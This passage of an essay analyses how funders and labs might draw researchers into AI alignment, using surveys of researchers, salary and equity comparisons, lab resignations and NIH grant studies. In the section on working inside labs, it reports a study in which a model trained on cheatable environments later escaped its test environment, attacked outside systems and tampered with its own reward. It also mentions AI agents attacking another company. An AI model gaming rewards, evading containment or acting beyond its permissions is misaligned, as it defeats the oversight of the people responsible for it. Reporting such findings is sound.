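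The Mexican and Zambian experiments support the case for better pay and career prospects, at least for employers that attract many applicants and choose carefully among them. Deserranno's results give critics reason to worry about unfamiliar organisations with few applicants. None of the three studies tested the critics' concern about honesty, for example by checking whether well-paid staff were less willing to tell a funder that their project had failed.

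The cost of higher pay may matter more than its effect on researchers' motivation. An institute that raises 20 researchers' salaries from $120,000 to $180,000 spends an extra $1.2 million a year, enough to hire ten more people at the old salary. If ten good candidates would come for $120,000, the raise has to improve quality a lot to be worthwhile. If the institute has already hired every suitable candidate who would work for that salary, it can't grow without paying more.

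## Surveys of machine learning researchers' views on safety research

About seven in ten machine learning researchers who answer surveys want society to prioritize AI safety research more. Most of them work on other subjects, so funders seem to have many sympathetic researchers to recruit. How many would switch depends on what they had in mind when they answered and why they don't already work on safety.

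### Support for more safety research

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, with four since 2016. It published the latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019 and reported it in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

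AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. The table shows the share who answered "more" or "much more", along with Zhang's result for a similar question.

| Survey year | Whom the team invited | Respondents | Response rate | Want higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two leading conferences | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| 2019 (Zhang) | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 | 17% | 68% |
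| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey.

Almost all of the increase came before 2020, well before ChatGPT. The level part of the series is easy to misread, because the question asks whether researchers want more safety research than there is at present. If safety research grew a great deal between 2019 and 2024 and 70% of researchers still wanted more, they wanted a larger total than before.

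Both teams defined safety broadly. AI Impacts included any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Its examples included interpretability, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), policy research and work on long-term threats to humanity. Zhang and colleagues described work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Testing whether a medical imaging system fails on blurred scans could count under either definition, so the 72% figure for safety research doesn't measure support for alignment alone.

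Many researchers who want more safety research do not want AI development to slow down. The 2024 respondents were asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Even if everyone who preferred a slower pace also wanted more safety research, another 38% of researchers would want it without a slowdown. A funder who presents alignment as part of a campaign to slow AI could put these researchers off.

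### How researchers rate the alignment problem

AI Impacts also asked about alignment itself. It showed respondents Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system with a slightly wrong objective would pursue it anyway, and try to keep itself running and acquire resources while doing so. It then asked whether this was an important problem and how it compared with other problems in AI.

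| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A very important problem, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% |
| Harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |
| More valuable to work on today than other problems | 8% | 27% |
| Less valuable to work on today than other problems | 63% | 40% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 54% of respondents to the 2023 survey called the problem very important or among the most important, and 57% called it harder than others. Still, respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that nearly all the questions stayed the same, so new wording is unlikely to explain the change since 2016.

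The last two rows matter most for recruitment. A researcher can believe that alignment is important and still think that nobody can make much progress on it until more advanced systems exist. In 2022, about 27% of respondents considered alignment more valuable to work on than the average problem in AI, and another 33% considered it about as valuable. Researchers in the second group have no reason to go to the trouble of switching unprompted, but might do so for a modest grant.

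### What worries researchers most

In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers with AI papers on arXiv, and they analysed 4,260 replies in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Their sample was broader than AI Impacts' because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The paper reports no question about the priority of safety research.

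In response to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 10.6% of the 3,718 people who answered mentioned malicious use, 9.9% incorrect or inappropriate use, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Only 4.0% mentioned alignment or control, and 3.4% mentioned existential risk, the danger of advanced AI causing an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. Coders could assign each answer to up to three categories, so the alignment and existential risk groups may overlap and together make up at most 7.4%.

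In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". Karanam did most of the coding and had read thousands of the replies. But a question that asks for only one worry cannot support so broad a conclusion, because someone who names misinformation may rank extinction second.

AI Impacts let respondents rate each concern separately. In 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In both surveys, researchers worried more about what people will do with AI than about AI acting on its own, but nearly half of the AI Impacts respondents also took the second danger seriously.

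Far more researchers worry mainly about misuse than about misalignment, so a grant programme that funds work on either problem may attract many applicants but few who want to work on alignment.

About half of O'Donovan's respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks), was inevitable. About 5% of those who thought so named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

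### Who answered, and how long ago

Most people who receive these surveys do not respond. In 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which it removed 472 from people it had invited by mistake. If 47% of those who did not respond wanted more safety research, the share among everyone invited would be just under half, compared with 72% among respondents.

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) summarizes the 2023 results. A reader objected in a comment that researchers who are not concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and would probably have answered differently.

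AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that the team paid respondents and sent many reminders. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, which means that few people quit when they saw questions about extinction. Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about that subject gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample.

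These are good reasons to think that alarmed researchers did not produce the median risk estimate. They support the 72% figure less strongly, because the checks concern a different question and an earlier survey with a higher response rate. The share wanting more safety research barely changed as response rates fell from 17% to 10%, which is mildly reassuring, though the same kinds of people may have chosen not to respond each time.

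The 7.6% response rate reported for O'Donovan's survey understates its problem with nonresponse, because it counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 replies, about 4% of the people invited. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to take part.

Question wording can also change the result. In 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that Zhang's team had found a median of 2% with a similar question.

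The samples include few people from frontier laboratories. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents them because the laboratories now publish less at the venues it draws on, and 77% of O'Donovan's respondents worked at universities or research organisations. This is a serious gap for anyone studying the opinions of the whole field, but it matters less to a funder who wants to know what academics think.

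Both surveys date from 2024, and opinions had recently been changing quickly. Between 2023 and 2024, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 5% to 10%. Portfolio reports that insiders' warnings about AI have since become almost daily news. In a Cybernews poll from October 2026, nearly 40% of the 103 respondents thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, the true figure could be from about 30% to 50%, even if the sample was perfectly random.

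### Which arguments researchers accept

Surveys seldom record the reasoning behind researchers' opinions. In 2022, Vael Gates, a researcher who studies how AI scientists think about risk, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of them authors at two leading conferences. *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers*, by Maheen Shermohammed and Gates (2023), analyses the conversations.

The interviewees were split on two arguments that Gates presented. One was that an advanced system might pursue an objective that differs from what people want. The other was that a system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

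Some who rejected the first argument thought engineers would solve alignment as a normal part of developing AI, or that testing would catch problems before release. Others pointed out that people's goals often conflict too, and that society copes. The most common replies to the second argument were that nobody would design an objective that led to such behaviour, and that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine. Seventeen interviewees said they were more concerned about misuse.

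Most of these objections are predictions about how AI systems will behave and how well developers will test them, so experiments could change the minds of researchers who raise them. Showing that a model behaves well in tests but badly afterwards would be direct evidence against the objection about testing. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, and some interviewees may have changed their minds since then because of similar evidence.

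In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to study whether researchers who disagree know the same arguments. He asked about their familiarity with safety concepts and their reactions to common objections. While 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The experts fell into two broad groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control.

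The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic ideas better. But people who already worry about AI may read more about it, in which case teaching the concepts to everyone else would change few minds. A survey taken at one time can't show whether familiarity leads to concern or the other way around.

Gates's interviews come closer to testing this, because each interviewee heard the arguments. Five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. A change at work is a stronger sign of interest than agreement in a survey, but the interviews had no comparison group, and people may have wanted to please an interviewer they had met.

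Field later took part in a set of 25 interviews, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of the researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. If they are right, a professor who takes up alignment may be unable to examine the most important models, even with a grant for salaries and computing.

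### Why researchers stay out of the field

People who want alignment to grow have suggested many reasons why more researchers don't join. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Suggested reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The problems are ill-defined | Interviewees said so |
| The work is premature | Interviewees said so, and surveys point the same way |
| The risk is small or unreal | Surveys measure the belief, but not its effect on careers |
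| Papers on safety are hard to publish | Mostly conjecture |
| The surrounding community is off-putting | Mostly conjecture, with one small related study |
| There is too little money | Mostly conjecture |

The best evidence for the first two comes from Shermohammed and Gates. Almost all interviewees who might consider alignment research said they would need to learn more about the problem, or need a more specific question or some incentive. Some who were not interested wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first. Others said they had different priorities or skills, or were not close enough to the frontier of AI to contribute.

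Researchers commonly disagree about the risk. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 49% of researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control below 10%. But many people would consider the problem urgent even at 5%, so a low estimate does not by itself explain why someone works on something other than safety.

The argument about publishing is that a new field has few standard tests, so reviewers find it hard to judge a paper and students take a risk by depending on one. This is more convincing for research on hypothetical future systems than for interpretability or robustness research, which appears regularly at the main conferences. A fair test of this argument would compare acceptance rates for safety papers and other papers by the same authors.

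Dislike of the community is a plausible reason because much early alignment work grew out of effective altruism and online forums, and some academics object to its priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI safety for putting "existential, long-term and speculative risks" ahead of more immediate ones. In 2022, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate introductions to AI safety. The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical ones, but the study covered reading preferences rather than career choices. A researcher who dislikes the community can also work on much the same problems under the name of robustness or interpretability.

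These surveys don't show how many academics would have started a safety project if they could have paid for it. A majority of O'Donovan's respondents thought the technology industry has too much influence over the priorities of AI research. Some of them might welcome money from a source with no product to sell, but the question didn't mention safety or grants.

### From approving of the field to entering it

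AI Impacts asked what society should prioritise, so respondents could call for more safety research but expect other people to do it. Heyes's distinction between people who want to do worthy work and people who only want it done applies here too.

Respondents also weren't asked how much more. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 machine learning researchers work on safety, and 720 would like that number to rise to 60. If 40 people switched to safety, all 720 would have what they wanted, and at least 680 of them would not have had to change their own work.

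Shermohammed and Gates provide a rough estimate of how many researchers might be willing to work on alignment. Gates asked some of the interviewees about this, and 13 of the 55 who answered (24%) were potentially interested. Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. If everyone who did not answer would have said no, the share would be 13 of 97 (13%). Both figures are well below 70%, and being potentially interested is a much weaker commitment than giving up a research programme.

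The interviewees who cited other skills and priorities were probably thinking of what they would lose by changing topic, but none of these surveys measured how much money it would take to get researchers to switch. A survey could do so by adapting the method that Sauermann and Roach used to find out what PhD candidates would accept in return for giving up publishing. It would describe a specific alignment project and ask respondents whether they would spend half their research time on it for three years in return for a grant of randomly varied size. People might say yes too easily because they would not have to do the work, but this would distort the overall rate of agreement more than the comparison between grant sizes.

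The answers could change how a funder divides its money. If 10% of researchers accepted a $200,000 grant and 14% accepted $600,000, offering the smaller grant to 1,000 people would cost $20 million and lead 100 to switch. Offering the larger one would cost $84 million and lead 140 to switch, so each of the additional 40 would cost $1.6 million. The funder would then do better to offer the smaller grant to more people.

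## Choosing between safety and capabilities teams inside AI companies

A researcher can work on AI safety and still earn a company salary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all employ safety researchers, so someone who joins a frontier laboratory can often choose between its safety and capabilities teams.

### How the work differs

According to Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, the company's alignment team trains language models to defeat its safety techniques. It also runs experiments in which AI systems debate each other, a proposed way to help people judge answers they could not check alone. Anthropic's pretraining team handles the first and largest stage of a model's training. Its projects include speeding up parts of the model's design and keeping training running when hardware fails, according to *Research Engineer, Pretraining*.

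Both teams recruit experienced software engineers who know machine learning, and the alignment team asks for only some familiarity with safety research. Another Anthropic team, which works to prevent misuse, required no safety experience in its recruiting post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. Changing topic is therefore probably easier for a company researcher than for a professor whose reputation and students depend on an older subject.

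The alignment job includes writing papers, blog posts and talks, but the pretraining team's sample projects include no publications. Safety staff still need their employer's permission to publish. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers, technology companies he did not name, would not let them publish.

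Safety staff can also run experiments that outsiders cannot. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a study of the company's own training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Researchers picked 80 environments in which a model had cheated or could cheat to earn rewards, and trained a large model on them. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Even a well-funded professor could not have run this study without access to these environments.

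Status is harder to observe, but one sign is whether a safety finding can interrupt the company's main work. Anthropic reports that in February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a new model after noticing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. The company also admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings from its automated monitors and left flawed environments in use. This is Anthropic's own account, and because fixing such environments also improves the product, it doesn't show what would happen if safety and revenue conflicted.

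### Similar salaries

OpenAI advertises the same salary range for an alignment post, *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), and a capabilities post, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*. It advertises a higher maximum salary for another alignment post. The table compares these and other recent postings.

| Company and post | Type of work | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misalignment research | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 |
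| OpenAI, pretraining safety | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment | Safety | $295,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning and reasoning | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment science | Safety | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic, pretraining | Capabilities | $350,000–$850,000 |

Anthropic's salary ranges for alignment and pretraining start at the same amount, but the pretraining maximum is 70% higher. In an older pair of postings, it was 25% higher, at $425,000 in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* compared with $340,000 for alignment. In the simple model from the theory section, someone who could earn the current maximum on either team would need a θ of at least 0.53 to choose alignment.

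The difference may reflect seniority more than topic, since a wide range can cover several job levels. Anthropic has also advertised $350,000 to $850,000 for a safety post on the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

If a researcher would earn the same on either team, pay can't explain which one they choose. But if OpenAI, for example, paid safety staff 50% more, some capabilities researchers might well switch, and we can't estimate how many from equal salaries. Similar salary ranges also don't prove that the two kinds of researcher are equally scarce, because a company may use one pay scale for all its research staff.

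These salaries make it harder for a funder to recruit people who already care about alignment. They can study it at Anthropic for at least $350,000, so a funder offering university grants competes with the company's safety team as well as its capabilities teams.

### Equity ties both groups to growth

Safety and capabilities staff own shares in the same company, so both become richer if it grows. Suppose a safety researcher has $3 million in equity and finds a problem with a new model. If reporting it would delay the model by three months and lower the company's value by 5%, she would lose $150,000 by doing so.

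An accident could cost her more. If an accident would halve the share price, she would break even or gain as long as the delay made it at least 10 percentage points less likely. Her equity gives her a financial reason to prevent accidents that would hurt Anthropic's or OpenAI's business, but not to prevent harm that falls only on people outside the company, which the share price may not reflect.

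Anthropic offers to match some of the equity its staff donate. An employee who plans to donate their shares still has a reason to want the company to grow, because their chosen charities would receive more.

### Counting safety staff

Public head counts are rough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen within months from about 30 to 16, a 47% drop. The two-year retention figure given two sections earlier implies that about 18% of all OpenAI staff leave each year. Kokotajlo's numbers suggest that safety staff left unusually fast, but they were one critic's count of a small group, and he had himself recently resigned.

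Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety, and another 500 on related work such as policy. This total includes universities and nonprofits as well as companies, and relies on rough estimates for many organisations.

Any count of safety staff depends on which jobs it includes. Anthropic divides its safety goals into security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and expects many of them to need people from across the company. In spring 2026, as part of an effort that began in April, it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic described the move publicly on 31 August. A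 broad count of safety staff could therefore have been about 150 higher in May than in August without any change in the number of alignment researchers.

The transfer shows that a company can redirect staff quickly when it decides a problem is urgent. Anthropic assigned the engineers, so their move isn't evidence of what they would have chosen.

### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Even if OpenAI kept this promise, the team's share would shrink as the company's computing power grew. A tenfold increase, for example, would reduce the share to 2%.

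Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised computing. Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue his alignment research, apparently because he wanted resources and influence that OpenAI had not given him.

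OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage wrote that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. That month, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned.

A team's work can continue after the team is closed. OpenAI reassigned many of the people involved and has continued to advertise alignment jobs. But a researcher who joins for a particular team's mission can't be sure the team will still exist when their shares vest.

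### Resignations and equity

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company's exit terms let it take back equity that departing staff had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After press reports about the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, so he kept the shares. His refusal is still strong evidence of his motives, because he expected it to cost him the shares.

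Jacob Coxon resigned from a capabilities job at Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that Anthropic's staff sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026).

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If his package had included $4 million in shares vesting evenly over four years, staying two more months would have brought him $500,000. Quitting for any other reason would have cost him the same amount, and he kept his equity in OpenAI. His decision probably cost him a lot of money, but he had not yet earned the shares he gave up.

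Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026), but he was still working there. Two people who agree that the danger is severe can make opposite choices, depending on whether they think they can reduce it from inside.

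### Moves and departures in 2026

Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist, called AI safety the most important issue of our time, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. Tiku reports that he is on leave from the University of Toronto, so he may be able to return if the work disappoints him. His statement suggests that the mission motivates him, though OpenAI also offers money, computing power and access to its models.

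In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Balesni accused the company of putting its near-term interests above safety, which OpenAI denied.

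Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing what the researchers shared. All three had often written publicly about AI safety in the weeks before. In September, Korbak had said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time, after overseeing the safety reports for 12 major model launches. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an essay in which Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called this criticism "substantial and correct". Robinson worried more about everyday safety practice than about human extinction, so concern about extinction isn't the only reason safety staff leave.

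Public resignations, like the published refusals of lab jobs discussed earlier, probably overstate the role of principle. Staff who stay may be bound by confidentiality or reluctant to criticise an employer whose shares they own. Public cases therefore can't show what share of safety researchers are dissatisfied, or whether they leave more often than capabilities researchers. They also don't show what would have happened to a company's models if a particular person had stayed.

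### Arguments about joining a safety team

Supporters of joining argue that safety researchers have the most influence inside the companies that build the models. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from a grantmaker to Anthropic in 2025, wrote that the company had a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction, but he joined because he thought he could do good by helping to shape the character of its models. Anthropic's decision to discard three days of training is an example of the kind of influence he had in mind.

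Leike's experience is evidence against this argument, since even the joint leader of a prominent team could not get the computing power he wanted. A defender could reply that he found a better position at Anthropic, so the problem was his employer rather than safety teams in general. Researchers can also influence a company after leaving it. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded a nonprofit for alignment research and advised the US government. He is now joining OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Coxon's resignation post had over 150 million views within days, far more than most safety papers ever get, but people listened partly because he had worked at the laboratories.

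Critics worry that respected safety researchers make a company look more careful than it is. Tiku notes that hiring academics gives companies some of the authority of outside experts. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, has promised never to work for a large technology company. A friend who works in Congress had told him that lawmakers preferred to hear from experts with ties to industry. Casper thinks the prospect of a company job already narrows what academics study and recommend. He would still accept money from AI laboratories if it came through a third party.

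Safety staff can also use their company's credibility to speak against its commercial interests, as Hubinger did when he publicly agreed with Coxon. It is less clear how safe this is now that OpenAI has fired three outspoken researchers, although the company says it did not fire them for their opinions.

Brundage, who has left OpenAI, regrets helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", which means releasing models gradually and learning from their use. He thinks it gave companies an excuse to release products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that gradual release had been a great success, and that if AI has become too dangerous to develop much further, people will have learned that from using it. The disagreement is partly about whether companies would have released the same products without the idea. If so, Brundage did little harm by helping to spread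 it.

A new safety researcher may also free a colleague for capabilities work. Suppose regulators and customers require a company to test each model before release, and the tests take 20 people. If Gita joins the testing team, the company can send one of the original 20 back to training models. Anthropic's product engineers returned to their old work once they had met the company's security goals. This objection is weaker for research the company wouldn't otherwise do. If Gita studies a long-term alignment problem that nobody else there would have worked on, she doesn't free anyone for capabilities work.

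Safety research can also make models more capable. Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. Critics say this research sped up the race between companies. Christiano replied in 2023 that companies would soon have found similar methods anyway, and that alignment researchers had needed the practical experience.

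Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. For each of dozens of models, they combined the results of ordinary capability tests into one score and compared it with the model's safety scores. Scores on several safety benchmarks, including one that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, closely tracked capability. A company could therefore present a more capable model as progress on safety.

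Ren and colleagues compared finished models, so their results do not show that safety research caused the gains in ability. Scores on some of the safety tests also had little relation to capability, or got worse as models became more capable. A researcher who joins a company but worries about speeding up AI could work on the problems those tests measure, if the company allows it.

### Who would take the job instead?

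The effect of joining a team depends on who would otherwise fill the post. Suppose Gita has an offer from a company's safety team. Her alignment work there would be worth 10 points a year. At a university, with a grant but less access to models, it would be worth 4. On a capabilities team she would do no alignment work. The next candidate for the safety post would contribute 9 points in that job or 2 elsewhere.

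| Total alignment work per year | Gita joins the safety team | Gita takes the grant | Gita joins a capabilities team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next candidate is nearly as good | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| No other suitable candidate | 10 | 4 | 0 |

If the next candidate is nearly as good as Gita, taking the grant gives the best result, because she adds 4 points at the university and the company loses only 1 by hiring the other person. If there is no other candidate, the post stays empty unless she takes it, so joining the safety team is best by 6 points.

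If Gita and the next candidate will both do alignment work somewhere, Gita should join the company only if her advantage over the other candidate is larger there than outside. Her advantage is 1 point inside the company (10 − 9) and 2 points outside (4 − 2). The safety team is a better choice than the capabilities team in both rows, even before counting any harm from faster capabilities research.

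The result would also change if the next candidate now works on capabilities. That person's work elsewhere would be worth 0 instead of 2, so the total would be 10 if Gita joined and still 13 if she took the grant. By declining the job, she would also draw someone away from capabilities work, at least until the company refilled that person's old post.

Applicants rarely know who would get the job if they turned it down. A famous researcher may be hard to replace, but fame in one field is a poor predictor of contributions to another, and nobody yet knows how much a number theorist like Tsimerman will add to AI safety. Some teams hire everyone who meets their standard instead of filling a fixed number of posts, so an applicant who declines leaves the team one person smaller. The Anthropic team that required no safety experience was hiring at several levels of seniority and would consider exceptional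 people outside its two main cities. This suggests that it had trouble finding enough good candidates. If so, the second row of the table is more accurate for a strong applicant.

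## Evaluations of research grants that tried to keep or redirect scientists

A grant can keep someone in research who would otherwise have left (retention), or it can change what a scientist studies (redirection). Suppose a foundation gives 100 professors three-year grants for alignment work. At the end, 97 are still at universities and 40 are working on alignment. If 95 would have stayed without the money and 30 would have worked on alignment anyway, the foundation has retained two people and redirected ten.

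### Finding a fair comparison

Nobody can observe what the winners would have done without their grants, and rejected applicants are a poor comparison group because committees pick people they expect to do well. The winners would probably have published more than the rejected applicants even without the money. Winners of an alignment grant may also write more about alignment because they had already planned to.

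Another problem is that grants look less useful than they are when rejected applicants can get money elsewhere. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, gives this as the reason studies in rich countries usually find small effects. Such studies measure the effect of one more source of funding rather than the effect of having any funding at all.

If funders awarded grants by lottery among good applicants, winners and losers would be alike on average. Funders rarely do this, so economists often compare applicants just above and just below a score cut-off, as Miserocchi and colleagues did with accepted and rejected conference authors who had similar scores. This method measures the effect only on people near the cut-off, who may respond differently from the strongest applicants.

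Targeted calls, in which a funder sets aside money for a narrow topic, help economists study how grants redirect scientists. Economists can see how much money was on offer, who applied, and how far the topic was from each scientist's earlier work.

### The price of a new topic

The most detailed study of redirection is *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers. It examines targeted calls for grant proposals at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Most NIH applicants propose their own ideas, but in these calls the agency sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a subject such as pediatric brain tumours or therapies for opioid abuse.

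To measure distance, Myers used the algorithm that finds related articles in the US National Library of Medicine's database. It compares the text of a call with a scientist's past papers. Each topic that two documents, a and b, have in common adds

λₐλ_b ÷ f

to their similarity score. λ (lambda) is larger when a document uses the topic more, and f is the topic's frequency across all documents. If one document in 100 mentions vaccines and one in 10,000 mentions Zika, a shared interest in Zika counts 100 times as much as an equally strong shared interest in vaccines.

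Myers paired about 140,000 scientists with the calls they could have entered, which gave 20 million pairs. On average, a scientist had about a one in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call. He estimated how that chance changed with similarity and with the purse, the total money on offer. A larger purse also attracts more rivals, which makes a call less appealing, so he predicted how many rivals each scientist would expect and adjusted for that number.

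The table shows four versions of the estimate, which differ in how they score a scientist's past work. The middle columns give the number of extra applications per 10,000 scientists.

| Past work compared with the call | One standard deviation more similar | Purse one standard deviation larger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest paper of the last five years | 17.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Median of all papers | 15.1 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
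| Average of all papers | 20.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Closest of all papers | 23.5 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The ratio is the increase in the purse needed to keep a scientist equally likely to apply when their work is one standard deviation less similar to the call. In the first row, the purse has to be 4.3 standard deviations larger.

Myers's main result is that moving a scientist one standard deviation further from their past work takes a fourfold increase in the NIH funding they can expect. An earlier abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year.

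Suppose Hugo, a virologist, has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. He can propose a project close to that work or one that is a standard deviation further away. A fourfold increase that adds $1 million starts from about $333,000 a year, so the more distant project would have to offer him about $1.33 million a year.

That money would not move Hugo far from his current research. Myers illustrates the typical range of next projects for such a scientist with three examples, all in virology: a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

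In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a plain-language account of the study, Myers (2019) estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change their work by 30%. That equals an extra $1 million a year for four years, though the two measures of distance may not be equal. He notes that $4 million is much more than NIH awards through any of its common grant types.

NIH data support the theory section's prediction that grants for a set topic would mostly attract people whose work was already close to it. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to the topic affected applications roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

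### How far to trust the estimate

Myers's model assumes that scientists know about every call. If a virologist never hears about a call on brain tumours, the model counts that as unwillingness to switch, and the estimated cost of getting scientists to switch is too high, because telling them about a grant is much cheaper than quadrupling it.

The choice of topics could also affect the result. NIH staff told Myers that they often used targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio. Scientists may have avoided those topics because they were unpromising, which would again make switching look more expensive than it is. But Congress also influences the topics, and it tends to favour diseases with active lobbies and good scientific opportunities, which could have the opposite effect.

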